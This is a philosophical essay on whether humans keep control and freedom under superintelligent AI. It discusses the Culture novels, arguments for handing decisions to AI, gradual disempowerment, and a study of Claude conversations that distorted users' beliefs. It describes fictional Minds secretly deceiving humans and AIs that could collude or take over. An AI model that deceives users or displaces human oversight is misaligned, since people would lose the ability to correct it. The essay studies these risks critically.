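The Culture is therefore a direct democracy by its constitution, but the novels give a different impression. In *Excession* (1996), a few Minds secretly trick a cruel civilisation, the Affront, into starting a war so that the Culture can subdue it, and nobody votes on the plan. Fetlińska says in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that machines are the protagonists of that book, and cites another critic's remark that the main plot takes place over the humans' heads. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says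 that the Minds govern the worlds where people live. This is plainly true aboard a starship, where Banks puts the status of humans "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though he says that even the most arrogant ship at least pretends to listen when they ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

People in the Culture seem to have real influence over parks and detours, but much less over the direction of their civilisation. Even when they win a vote, they depend on the Minds to carry out the result and couldn't force the Minds to do so. This seems inconsistent with Banks's comments on economics in the same essay. He thinks the planned economies of the twentieth century lacked the decisive participation of ordinary citizens in setting goals, and he calls that participation vital.

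Banks also saw that his citizens might feel useless. Factories in the Culture need hardly any supervision, but people can supervise them as much as they want. Other citizens take comfort in the work of Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations and tries to improve the worse ones. Most never join it, so they feel useful only vicariously.

### A gifted human in *The Player of Games*

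Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is a bored game player, one of the Culture's best. A small drone tempts him into cheating in a match, then blackmails him into accepting an invitation from Contact. He travels to the Empire of Azad, where a complex game determines people's careers and the winner becomes emperor. Gurgeh beats one opponent after another and then outplays the emperor, and the empire collapses. He learns only afterwards that Special Circumstances, the secret branch of Contact, sent him there to bring this about. Readers discover on the last page that the drone that accompanied him was the blackmailer in disguise.

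Gurgeh wins the game through long study and his own brilliant play, so he has the effort and achievement that people in Bostrom's solved world have to look for in artificial challenges. His victory also matters to millions of people. But he has no control over what it is for. The machines planned the fall of the empire without him, so it is their achievement rather than his.

Gurgeh can be angry with Special Circumstances, but he has no way to remove it. Soldiers and diplomats also often serve plans that nobody has explained to them, but in a democracy they can find out later and help vote the government out.

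The machines probably didn't need Gurgeh, either. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, an online essay, calls Special Circumstances a sham because the Minds could build artificial bodies that would outperform any of its human agents. If that is right, Gurgeh's mission was a sort of gift, like the mountain Ben climbs for Ana, though Gurgeh didn't know it was one.

### The main characters of history

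In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI safety, says the trouble with the Culture is the Minds themselves, even if they never meddle. He compares them to Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly help save Narnia from a witch, but Yudkowsky thinks their help is unnecessary because Aslan could have done it alone. He asks readers to imagine having the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds. He expects many to prefer that world because humans would still be the main characters.

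In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks describes Contact's good works as the only justification for the Culture's easy life. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". The Minds could do the same work better and faster, and people who live only to rescue others will have nothing to live for once there is no one left to rescue. He argues that a life has to be good enough to justify itself.

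Yudkowsky would like people to grow into something like Minds themselves, gradually enough to enjoy it. Until then, he would prefer a superintelligence without consciousness, so that it wouldn't be a rival character. This may help people feel less overshadowed, but they would have no more say under an unconscious ruler than under a conscious one. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that some people would want to grow much faster than others, and whoever got there first could make everybody else superfluous again.

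An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that most people have never been main characters. A farmer in fourteenth-century Poland often went hungry and had no more influence on history than a citizen of the Culture has. If her life could be meaningful, the life of a Culture citizen can be too.

This is hard to dispute about individuals, but Yudkowsky is talking about humanity, and other people did make history even if the farmer didn't. Perhaps she could share in that, just as people who had nothing to do with the Moon landing are proud of it. But if vicarious pride is enough, citizens of the Culture can be proud of Contact. The difference may be that the farmer's grandson had some chance of becoming a bishop or leading a revolt, whereas no ordinary human in the Culture can do what a Mind does. But such a small chance can hardly have given her life most of its meaning.

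More importantly, the comparison leaves out how much other people needed the farmer. She didn't matter to kings, but she mattered in her village, and her children would have starved without her. Someone in the Culture matters little to history or to the people around them, unless friends and family need them for who they are. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore most convincing as a complaint about no longer being needed. The loss of political control requires a separate argument.

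### The argument from freedom

The philosopher Philip Pettit supplies the main idea for that argument. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which freedom means independence from anyone else's will. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him orders or punishes him. The slave does as he likes all day, but only because his master allows it, so Pettit concludes that the slave isn't free.

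In Pettit's definition, someone dominates another person to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are unfree if anyone dominates them, even if that person never interferes.
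2. A power to interfere is arbitrary unless the people subject to it can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, stop it.
3. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in people's choices, and they couldn't stop it.
4. So people living with a superintelligence would be unfree, however friendly it was.

Sparrow considers this a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks they should see the prospect as a threat.

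Many people hold what philosophers call the negative view of liberty, on which a person is free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. The kindly master is a serious problem for this view, since it seems absurd to call his slave free. But perhaps the slave's situation is bad only because he is always in danger, since even a kindly master can lose his temper, go bankrupt or die. If so, a superintelligence that was certain to stay benevolent would not be like a master.

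Sparrow considers this case and admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that was incapable of wanting to harm them would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, or that a thing with such fixed desires would count as an agent. Such an AI might also keep serving an outdated idea of people's interests.

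How convincing this is depends on how one imagines the kindly master once the danger has gone. Suppose an angel guaranteed that the master would never interfere. The slave would have nothing to fear, but he would still have the status of a slave and legally be someone's property. This seems bad even without the danger, but much of what is bad about it is the insult of being regarded as property, and a superintelligence need not regard people that way.

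Sparrow also has to defend his claim about arbitrary power, since a benevolent AI would always consider people's interests. He answers that a ruler has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that the ruler must listen to people's arguments and people must be able to check the ruler's power if they remain unconvinced. A Mind that consults its passengers meets only the first requirement.

Pettit proposes an informal test for domination, the "eyeball test", in which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence, as dogs do to their owners, but Banks's characters tease the Minds, argue with them and sometimes sulk. Either these characters are freer than Sparrow would allow, or the eyeball test fails to detect domination when the ruler is kind enough to put everyone at ease.

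The argument also leaves out how much people dominate one another now. Sparrow observes that many women and employees know from experience that someone can make trouble for them on a whim. In the Culture, nobody needs a husband's income or an employer's goodwill, and anyone can move to another Orbital. Each person would have one reliable machine as a master instead of several unreliable humans. A woman who escaped a violent husband this way might reasonably feel freer, though she may not be free in Pettit's sense.

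### God as a benevolent master

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful being could interfere in anyone's life, nobody could vote it out, and it too would fail the eyeball test. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks this will surprise many believers in republican freedom, and that people who want God to exist have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

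Philosophers who share Kahane's doubts about living under a perfectly good superior being could accept the conclusion about God, so the comparison is no objection to their view. But Luck's positive case doesn't depend on the comparison.

Luck asks readers to compare two futures. In both, new technology makes people decadent, and they decide to protect their luxuries by attacking every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first, their AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops them. The second future is obviously better, even though the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom rather than maximum freedom. By this he means as much freedom as is compatible with an AI that steps in when that is right.

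Luck also compares the AI to parents, drawing on the philosopher Anca Gheaus. Parents dominate young children, who would be worse off if their parents had no such power. He acknowledges that adults are different. Children also grow up, and good parents give them more control each year until they don't need permission for anything. An AI could do the same under Yudkowsky's plan for people to grow into Minds, but in the Culture most people never become the Minds' equals, however long they live.

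Luck is right that domination can be worth accepting. But he also claims that if a friendly superintelligence is the right kind of agent, the loss of freedom won't be what makes it bad. This doesn't follow, because a loss of freedom can be worth accepting and still be bad. His example also supports only giving an AI the power to prevent atrocities. An AI could stop a genocide and leave taxes, schools and hospitals to the voters, so accepting it as a safeguard gives people little reason to let it govern.

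Luck's case gets more support from a remark he quotes from Pettit. After setting out everything a state must do to protect its citizens from domination, Pettit wonders whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could keep such a state going. People do tend to abuse power, but the remark makes machines attractive as honest officials in a republic, where citizens could still dismiss them.

If Sparrow is right, people in the Culture lack freedom, but their lives could still have meaning. While enslaved, Frederick Douglass secretly taught other enslaved people to read. His masters were far worse than the Minds, yet few people would call his teaching meaningless. But his pupils needed him, and hardly anyone in the Culture needs a teacher.

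### Which conditions of legitimate rule would fail

People already accept some authorities who know more than they do, such as central bankers and judges. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks which of the conditions that make such authority acceptable would still hold if a superintelligence had it. The AI in the paper has much less power than one that governs everything, because it handles a single limited matter, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. People can suspend it, they have to renew its authority regularly, and it at least tries to do its job.

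Rost takes six conditions from political theory and AI safety, and illustrates each with a human institution.

| Condition | A human example | What goes wrong with a superintelligence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A judge writes reasons that a patient reader can follow | Its real reasons may be beyond anyone | New political theory |
| Accountability | Legislators question central bankers and can replace them | Nobody can judge its answers | Technical progress |
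| Correction | Cincinnatus became dictator of Rome and resigned after sixteen days | It has to accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Non-domination | Courts and governments can overrule the European Commission | People can't effectively resist it | New political theory |
| Keeping decisions local | National parliaments can object to European laws | It does everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better institutions |
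| Resilience | Regulators added overlapping safeguards after the 2008 crash | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost argues that these conditions currently work as separate checks. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether prices are rising too fast and appoint someone else to run it. With a superintelligence, several would fail at once, because they all depend on people being able to judge what the ruler is doing. He thinks theorists of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, and haven't said so because it was always true.

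He recognises that conditions drawn from democratic theory might inevitably count against a non-democratic ruler. He replies that they give varied results for existing institutions, which shows that they can be used to distinguish between institutions. This only partly answers the objection, since all those institutions have human members, and someone who thinks only good outcomes matter would not accept the conditions in the first place.

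Rost takes that position seriously and considers good results the strongest argument for rule by AI. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning as long as they can check its record. But a superintelligence's record would be hard to check. Suppose it changes the school system and reports twenty years later that children are thriving. People would have to know what would have happened otherwise and whether the AI's measure of thriving was a good one. The AI would be the leading expert on both questions.

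A benevolent AI would try to explain itself honestly. Rost allows that better tools for studying AI could restore legitimacy if the AI's reasoning is only hard to access, and that the problem is permanent only if humans are incapable of understanding that reasoning. Even then, mathematicians could use Lean to confirm its proofs, because they agree on what a proof is. People disagree about what fairness requires, so no program can confirm that a budget is fair.

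Unlike Rost's example, the Culture has many Minds. Rost suggests that several AIs with different goals might check one another and make the system less fragile. This happens in the novels, where Minds quarrel, conspire and sometimes expose one another. But these checks protect humans only as long as some powerful Mind takes their side. Similarly, medieval barons limited the power of kings but did little for the freedom of their own peasants.

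### Whether self-government is good in itself

Suppose two towns have exactly the same laws, schools and parks. In one, the residents argue and vote. In the other, an AI acts as a result machine for politics, choosing on its own whatever the residents would have voted for. If voting is valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, the second town lacks nothing, and its residents save the time they would have spent arguing and voting.

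Rost draws on the work of Andreas Follesdal, who studies the division of power between levels of government. Follesdal thinks the second town does lack something. He thinks it is valuable in itself for communities to decide matters that mainly affect them, so they may reasonably keep a decision even when a higher authority would decide better. The same thought may explain why people in colonies wanted independence even if they didn't expect better government. The Filipino leader Manuel Quezon famously preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans.

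By contrast, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, suggests in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that taking part in democracy is plausibly valuable only for its results. He points out that people already leave most decisions to representatives, that few object to keeping children from voting, and that nobody expects a popular vote on which cancer drugs to develop.

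These examples are weaker than they look, because in each one somebody keeps or later gains a power that people would not have under an AI they couldn't remove. Voters can dismiss their representatives, children will later be able to vote, and a cancer patient may refuse the drug. But the examples show that people are happy to give up many decisions when others are better at making them.

Quezon's remark supports Follesdal less than it seems to, because Quezon reportedly added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, which is a reason based on results. People have so much experience of distant rulers governing badly that it is hard to tell whether they object to distant rule itself or only to bad results. The same difficulty arose with Nozick's machines.

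Some philosophers defend democracy as a way of treating people as equals. Thomas Christiano, for example, argues that institutions must do this in a way people can recognise. This argument is a weaker objection to AI rule than one might expect, because if an AI ruled everyone, all humans would have equal political power, which no democracy today has achieved.

Self-government probably has some value of its own, since the second town seems to be missing something even when one tries hard to imagine that nothing will go wrong. Unlike the residents of the first town, its residents don't decide how they live together. But this value can't be large enough to justify many deaths. If a parliament's mistakes with the hospital budget kill a thousand people whom the AI would have saved, the quality of the debate doesn't make up for their deaths. The case for self-government is stronger where mistakes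 do little harm, or where neither option would be a mistake, as when a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre.

### What a voter would lose

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. For one vote to do so, the voter's state had to be tied without it, and the national result had to depend on that state. They put the chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average voter, and about 1 in 10 million in a few close states.

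On average, someone who voted in fifteen presidential elections between the ages of 18 and 78 would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever deciding one. That voter never controlled the country, so it would be strange to say she had lost control of it if AI took over and her chance fell to zero.

A vote can be valuable even if it is very unlikely to decide the election. Suppose one candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off than the other would, for a total benefit of $30 billion. If a vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of securing that benefit, it is worth $500, so an informed and public-spirited voter does about as much good as someone who gives away $500. But this good comes entirely from choosing the better candidate, so none of it is lost if an AI would choose at least as well.

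In the 2008 US presidential election, 131 million voters together had complete power to choose between the candidates. Barack Obama won by more than nine million votes, so no single voter decided the result. If AI made that decision instead, the voters together would lose all their power, even though each of them would lose almost none.

There is no contradiction here, because the chance of casting the deciding vote doesn't measure a person's share in a joint decision. If five people push a car out of the snow when four would have been enough, none of them was necessary, but they all helped to move it. Similarly, everyone who voted for Obama helped to elect him. If an AI chose the president, people would have no joint decision to share in. How much this matters to someone depends on how much of her life she gives to politics. The loss would be small for someone who votes every four years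 and then forgets about it, but a campaigner who has spent thirty years on prison reform would lose the point of much of her work.

People have more control to lose over local decisions than over national ones. In a town meeting of 101 people, if each of the other hundred is equally likely to vote either way, one person has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. She can also speak beforehand and change a few minds. An AI that took over national elections but left the town meeting alone would take much less control from her than one that did the reverse. In this respect Banks let his citizens keep the right votes, since they have the most say over the places where they live.

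### The case for handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should aim to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. He wrote his essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, but it expresses his personal view. He argues that AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He wants to hand decisions only to AIs that reflect on moral questions, change their minds for good reasons, and have first done well on smaller tasks such as running a company.

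His main argument is that people are bad at morality. Nearly all past societies accepted terrible things, including slavery and torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first without such blind spots. He thinks we may be ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and that we might one day ignore the suffering of conscious computer programs, which could vastly outnumber humans. He roughly guesses that a future not guided by moral reflection would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. He concludes that these stakes outweigh any harm from taking decisions away from humans.

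He says it isn't enough for people to stay in charge and ask the AI for advice, because they would ignore unwelcome advice. He compares a human veto over a superintelligence to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

The comparison works only if everyone agrees on the goal. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win the game. In politics people also disagree about what to aim for, so a citizen's veto is often more like a client's veto over an architect. The architect knows far more about buildings, but the client may still refuse a beautiful house that she doesn't want to live in. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that if there are moral truths, some goals are mistaken. An AI in 1800 that freed every slave against the wishes of the voters would have been right, and the slaves had no vote anyway. This is a powerful example, but the slaves could have voted too once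 they were free, so it again supports only an AI that prevents atrocities.

It would also be hard to know when an AI was wise enough. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether it is better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about many of the questions he most wants answered, such as how many people there should be, so they would have no agreed answers to check its answers against. In a follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60% chance that people could ever build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI didn't find them, he thinks it would probably come closer than humans. That may be true, but it is a weaker reason to give up control than a known solution would be.

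Someone might also secretly shape the AI's values before the handover and so rule through it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree on important plans, while investigators watch for collusion. That would make a takeover harder, though AIs trained on similar data might share the same mistakes. He also wants an early handover to be reversible.

He offers people who want a say in decisions a compromise in which humans govern the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, so most would give up little that they care about. But humans would still control decisions such as hospital budgets, and much of the case for better decision-makers starts with decisions like these.

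The handover could happen without any human losing the vote. Bentham's Bulldog would be happy to see it happen by giving political rights to conscious AIs, as the Culture does. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could one day be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. If every human and every digital mind had one vote, humans together would have about one quadrillionth of the votes.

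## People who keep the authority but follow the AI's advice

Bentham's Bulldog worries that people who stayed in charge and only consulted the AI would ignore its advice. But they might instead keep their power to vote on, veto and approve decisions, and find that it nearly always makes sense to do what the AI recommends.

The British monarch is in a similar position. No bill becomes law without royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch has formal control but little real control. Real control also requires enough understanding and power to change the outcome.

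People can delegate decisions without losing real control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the delegate, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A shop owner who leaves her accounts to an accountant is still in control if she can read them and hire someone else.

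### A hundred decisions

Suppose a mayor has to sign every decision her town makes, and an AI advises her on each one. In a year she faces 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to license a clinic, and each has a right answer. Alone, she would get 70 right. The AI gets 95 right. They disagree on 31 choices, and she is right on 3 of those and the AI on 28. They agree on the other 69, and are both right on 67 and both wrong on 2.

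| What the mayor does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always overrides the AI | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 82.5 on average |
| Overrides it six times, and is right in two of them | 93 |
| Always follows the AI | 95 |
| Overrides it only in the 3 cases where she is right | 98 |

If she never overrides the AI, the town does exactly as well as it would if the AI's recommendations were approved automatically. Her overrides help the town only if more than half of them are correct. That is difficult, because when she and the AI disagree, she is wrong more than nine times as often as she is right. Suppose she overrides the AI only when she has a strong hunch, and she has one in 2 of the 3 cases where she is right. If she also has one in just 2 of the 28 cases where she is wrong, she is back at 95, no better than if she had never overridden the AI.

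The example ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. If the AI recommends felling an ancient wood and the mayor disagrees, there is about a 10% chance that she is right. Wrongly refusing might delay some houses by a year, while wrongly agreeing would destroy the wood permanently. She should refuse if wrongly destroying the wood would be more than about nine times as bad as wrongly delaying the houses. The example also leaves out choices whose right answer depends on what the residents want. Whether the town should build a swimming pool or a theatre depends mostly on their wishes, which the AI has to learn from them.

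The mayor might also keep her authority as insurance, in case the AI gets worse. For that to work, she would have to notice the decline and be able to do the job herself. If ten years of signing without much thought reduced her own score from 70 to 55, and she took the decisions back from an AI that still scored 95, the town would get 40 fewer right answers a year instead of 25. She would have less real control, even though nobody had reduced her formal powers.

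Other people's reactions would also discourage her from overriding the AI. If she overrode it and was wrong, everyone could see that she had ignored good advice, whereas any reasonable mayor could have made the same mistake by following it. Voters who compared towns would probably replace a mayor who scored 70 with one who scored 95, so elections would favour candidates who promised to sign.

### How a society could stop depending on people

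A single mayor who follows an AI's advice could still change her mind, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a whole society might lose that ability. It would be enough for AI to gradually replace human work and thought wherever it does better, even if no AI rebelled or deceived anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present because people influence them in two ways. One is deliberate, for instance voting and choosing what to buy. The other comes just from being necessary. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't risk turning all of them against it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

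Companies need workers, and the wages they pay make those workers customers whom other companies have to please. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. People also stop making economic decisions themselves, because a firm whose managers overrule a better AI will lose business to one whose managers follow its advice.

Culture has always depended on people to create, choose and pass on stories and ideas, so an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it would have trouble spreading. AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and choose much of it for them. People would still be the audience, but the most successful material might spread by exploiting their weaknesses.

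The state could come to rely on automated companies for taxes and on AI to do the work of officials and security forces. Citizens might keep their constitution and elections, and remain legally sovereign. But they would have trouble understanding what the state did, and the state would no longer need their cooperation.

Each of these losses can speed up the others. Suppose an automated haulage company no longer needs drivers. The drivers' union can't threaten a strike, and its members have less money to give to political campaigns. The company has more money, and spends some of it on lobbying and on persuading the public that human drivers are dangerous. Parliament then repeals the rule that every lorry must have a driver, and other companies automate too. In the past, people who were losing influence in one of these systems could use another to get it back, as when workers with little power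 over their employers voted for laws to protect themselves. If people become unnecessary in all three at about the same time, they may have no way to regain their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to suffer from this, because markets and bureaucracies have no concern for anyone's welfare and may stop serving people they don't need. A well-meaning superintelligence would look after people whether it needed them or not, so in that case the argument supports only part of their conclusion. People could be prosperous but unable to take back control. They would then depend on the AI's goodwill, which Sparrow would call domination.

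### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this even if they notice it, because the groups that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might otherwise restrain them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that they consider only feedback that makes the loss of control worse, and leave out feedback that could slow it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland's history of warfare: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

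Jedlička also argues that expectations can change events. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take control might organise against it long before it is able to. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

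He is right that nobody should treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. But his argument shows only that events could take a different course at many points, not that they will turn out in people's favour. Resistance would also have to come before people had lost most of their bargaining power, since drivers can strike only while somebody needs them to drive. And people who get good results from an adviser have less reason to resist than people who have lost their jobs to a machine. The mayor's residents, for example, would have to campaign for a change that led to more mistakes.

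Another objection is that a loyal adviser would warn people. If the mayor asked whether her town was becoming too dependent on AI, an honest AI would tell her. The warning might not help a single town, which would fall behind its neighbours if it alone went back to human judgement. But the AI could propose an agreement between all the towns, and a superintelligence would be good at arranging one. This is a strong reason to doubt that people under a benevolent AI would lose control without noticing. It would be an odd kind of control, though, since they would keep it largely because the AI wanted them to.

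### What people hand over to an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her realising, into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might submit a public comment that the AI wrote at her request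 but that doesn't express her view.

Following an AI's advice disempowers people if it leaves them with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that aren't really theirs. Deference alone isn't disempowering, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another person's authority. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either. Someone who relies on satellite navigation isn't disempowered by being unable to steer by the stars.

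The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's deepest values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where the potential exists because the doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. The patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her own interests.

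To protect people's privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient with only four levels, because a rating of "mild" passes unless the human chose "severe".

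Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. They estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

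They also found signs that some people had actually been disempowered. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since users who regret taking Claude's advice don't always tell Claude.

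In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average where users had evidently acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. This makes sense, because someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy thinks they have learned something. So users' approval is poor evidence that an AI's influence is harmless.

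The study is mainly about bad advice. A wise and honest superintelligence wouldn't confirm anyone's delusions, and it might know a person's values well enough never to recommend anything that conflicted with them. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, the mayor who follows such an AI in all 100 cases isn't disempowered. They also recognise a more structural kind of disempowerment, in which people have fewer ways to influence the world, but examining conversations one at a time can't reveal it.

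### Motivation after working with AI

Keeping control also requires people to want to use it. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) reports four online experiments with a total of 3,562 participants, who did ordinary office tasks such as drafting emails, brainstorming ideas and writing a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without help.

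Wu and colleagues report that people produced better work with AI, but were no better at the next task when they did it alone. Switching from AI to solo work made them feel more in control, but they were more bored, and their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task for its own sake, fell significantly.

According to Fortune, the researchers think people become disconnected from the work when they don't feel fully in charge of the output. This explains only part of the result, because motivation was lower in the solo task, where people felt more in charge. They may have found the work dull after seeing how quickly AI could do it. If so, giving decisions back to people wouldn't be enough to make them care about them. A mayor who had signed the AI's recommendations for years might not want to decide the next case herself, even though she had the power to.

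The participants did short tasks for strangers, with little at stake, so the experiments are weak evidence about a mayor who cares about her town. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* also cites contrary evidence from experiments in which AI-assisted teaching made students more motivated than conventional teaching did.

How people work with AI probably matters more than whether they use it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes research in which employees found their jobs more meaningful when they took an active part in decisions with AI and stayed accountable for the results. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people who play only a passive part in the early stages of creative work can end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and the best writers may lose the most. Signing whatever the AI recommends would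 leave the mayor accountable but passive.

### The patient and the person who asks about everything

Suppose a woman with pneumonia asks her doctor which antibiotic to take, and takes the one the doctor recommends. She has deferred completely, but she seems as autonomous as before. She wants to get well, and the doctor is helping her do it. She can ask for a second opinion, and she can tell within days whether the drug is working. Insisting on her own choice of antibiotic would make her less able to live as she wants.

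Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study deferred much more widely. One group consulted Claude about their health, children, work and relationships in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and asked things like "should I shower or eat first". Many of these users were in distress, and some said they couldn't make decisions at all. Their reliance may have been as much a symptom of their troubles as a cause.

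A healthier hypothetical case is a better test. A cheerful man asks a superintelligence about everything because its answers are so good. It tells him what to cook, which party to vote for and whether to forgive his brother. He is free to stop, and he approves of the arrangement when he thinks about it.

On one view of autonomy, this is all he needs. A person is autonomous if they endorse how they live after reflecting on it, and nobody has manipulated them into endorsing it. A nun who takes a vow of obedience can then be autonomous, although her superiors decide how she spends her days. On a more demanding view, a person must also keep directing their own life, so both the nun and the cheerful man have used their autonomy to give it up.

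In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who can't manage them alone. People could either assert their agency and get worse results or submit to the AI. Krook thinks that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. He supports this mainly by responding to defenders of American slavery, who claimed that slaves were happy. He argues that people in captivity can't be truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

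Douglass was right about slavery, but his remark doesn't help Krook much. If slaves are miserable, their misery is enough to condemn slavery, so the example doesn't show whether losing autonomy would be bad for someone who really was happy. Krook also expects it to become "illogical" for people to make their own decisions once an AI would make them better. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomy is worth more than any reward, since it would then be logical to accept worse results to keep it. He could answer that each decision looks too small to be worth keeping, and people notice what they have lost only when they have given up nearly all of them. This would explain how people could gradually lose their autonomy, but it doesn't show that no benefit could make up for the loss.

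The claim that no reward is enough is too strong. The patient would happily let a doctor choose her drugs for the rest of her life. But there is good reason to think the cheerful man has lost something she hasn't, because people find out what they value partly by making decisions. If he had struggled over whether to forgive his brother, he might have discovered that he cared more about loyalty than about being right. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values, and that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its judgement for theirs. The AI's advice at first fits values the man formed on his own, but after thirty years its earlier advice has largely produced the values it fits, so his approval of the arrangement is no longer an independent check on it.

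Parents, friends and priests have always shaped people's values too, but they usually disagree with one another, so a person has to decide whom to listen to. The man could recover some of this by asking several AIs with different outlooks, or by asking for the arguments on each side and making up his own mind.

Freely choosing to defer therefore seems to be an exercise of autonomy when a person has her own aims and can still judge whether deferring serves them. The patient easily meets both conditions. The mayor meets them if she and her residents set the town's aims and she can tell when the AI is serving those aims badly. To keep that ability, she would have to continue making some decisions herself, including some that the AI would make better.

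## Worlds in which some decisions are reserved for humans

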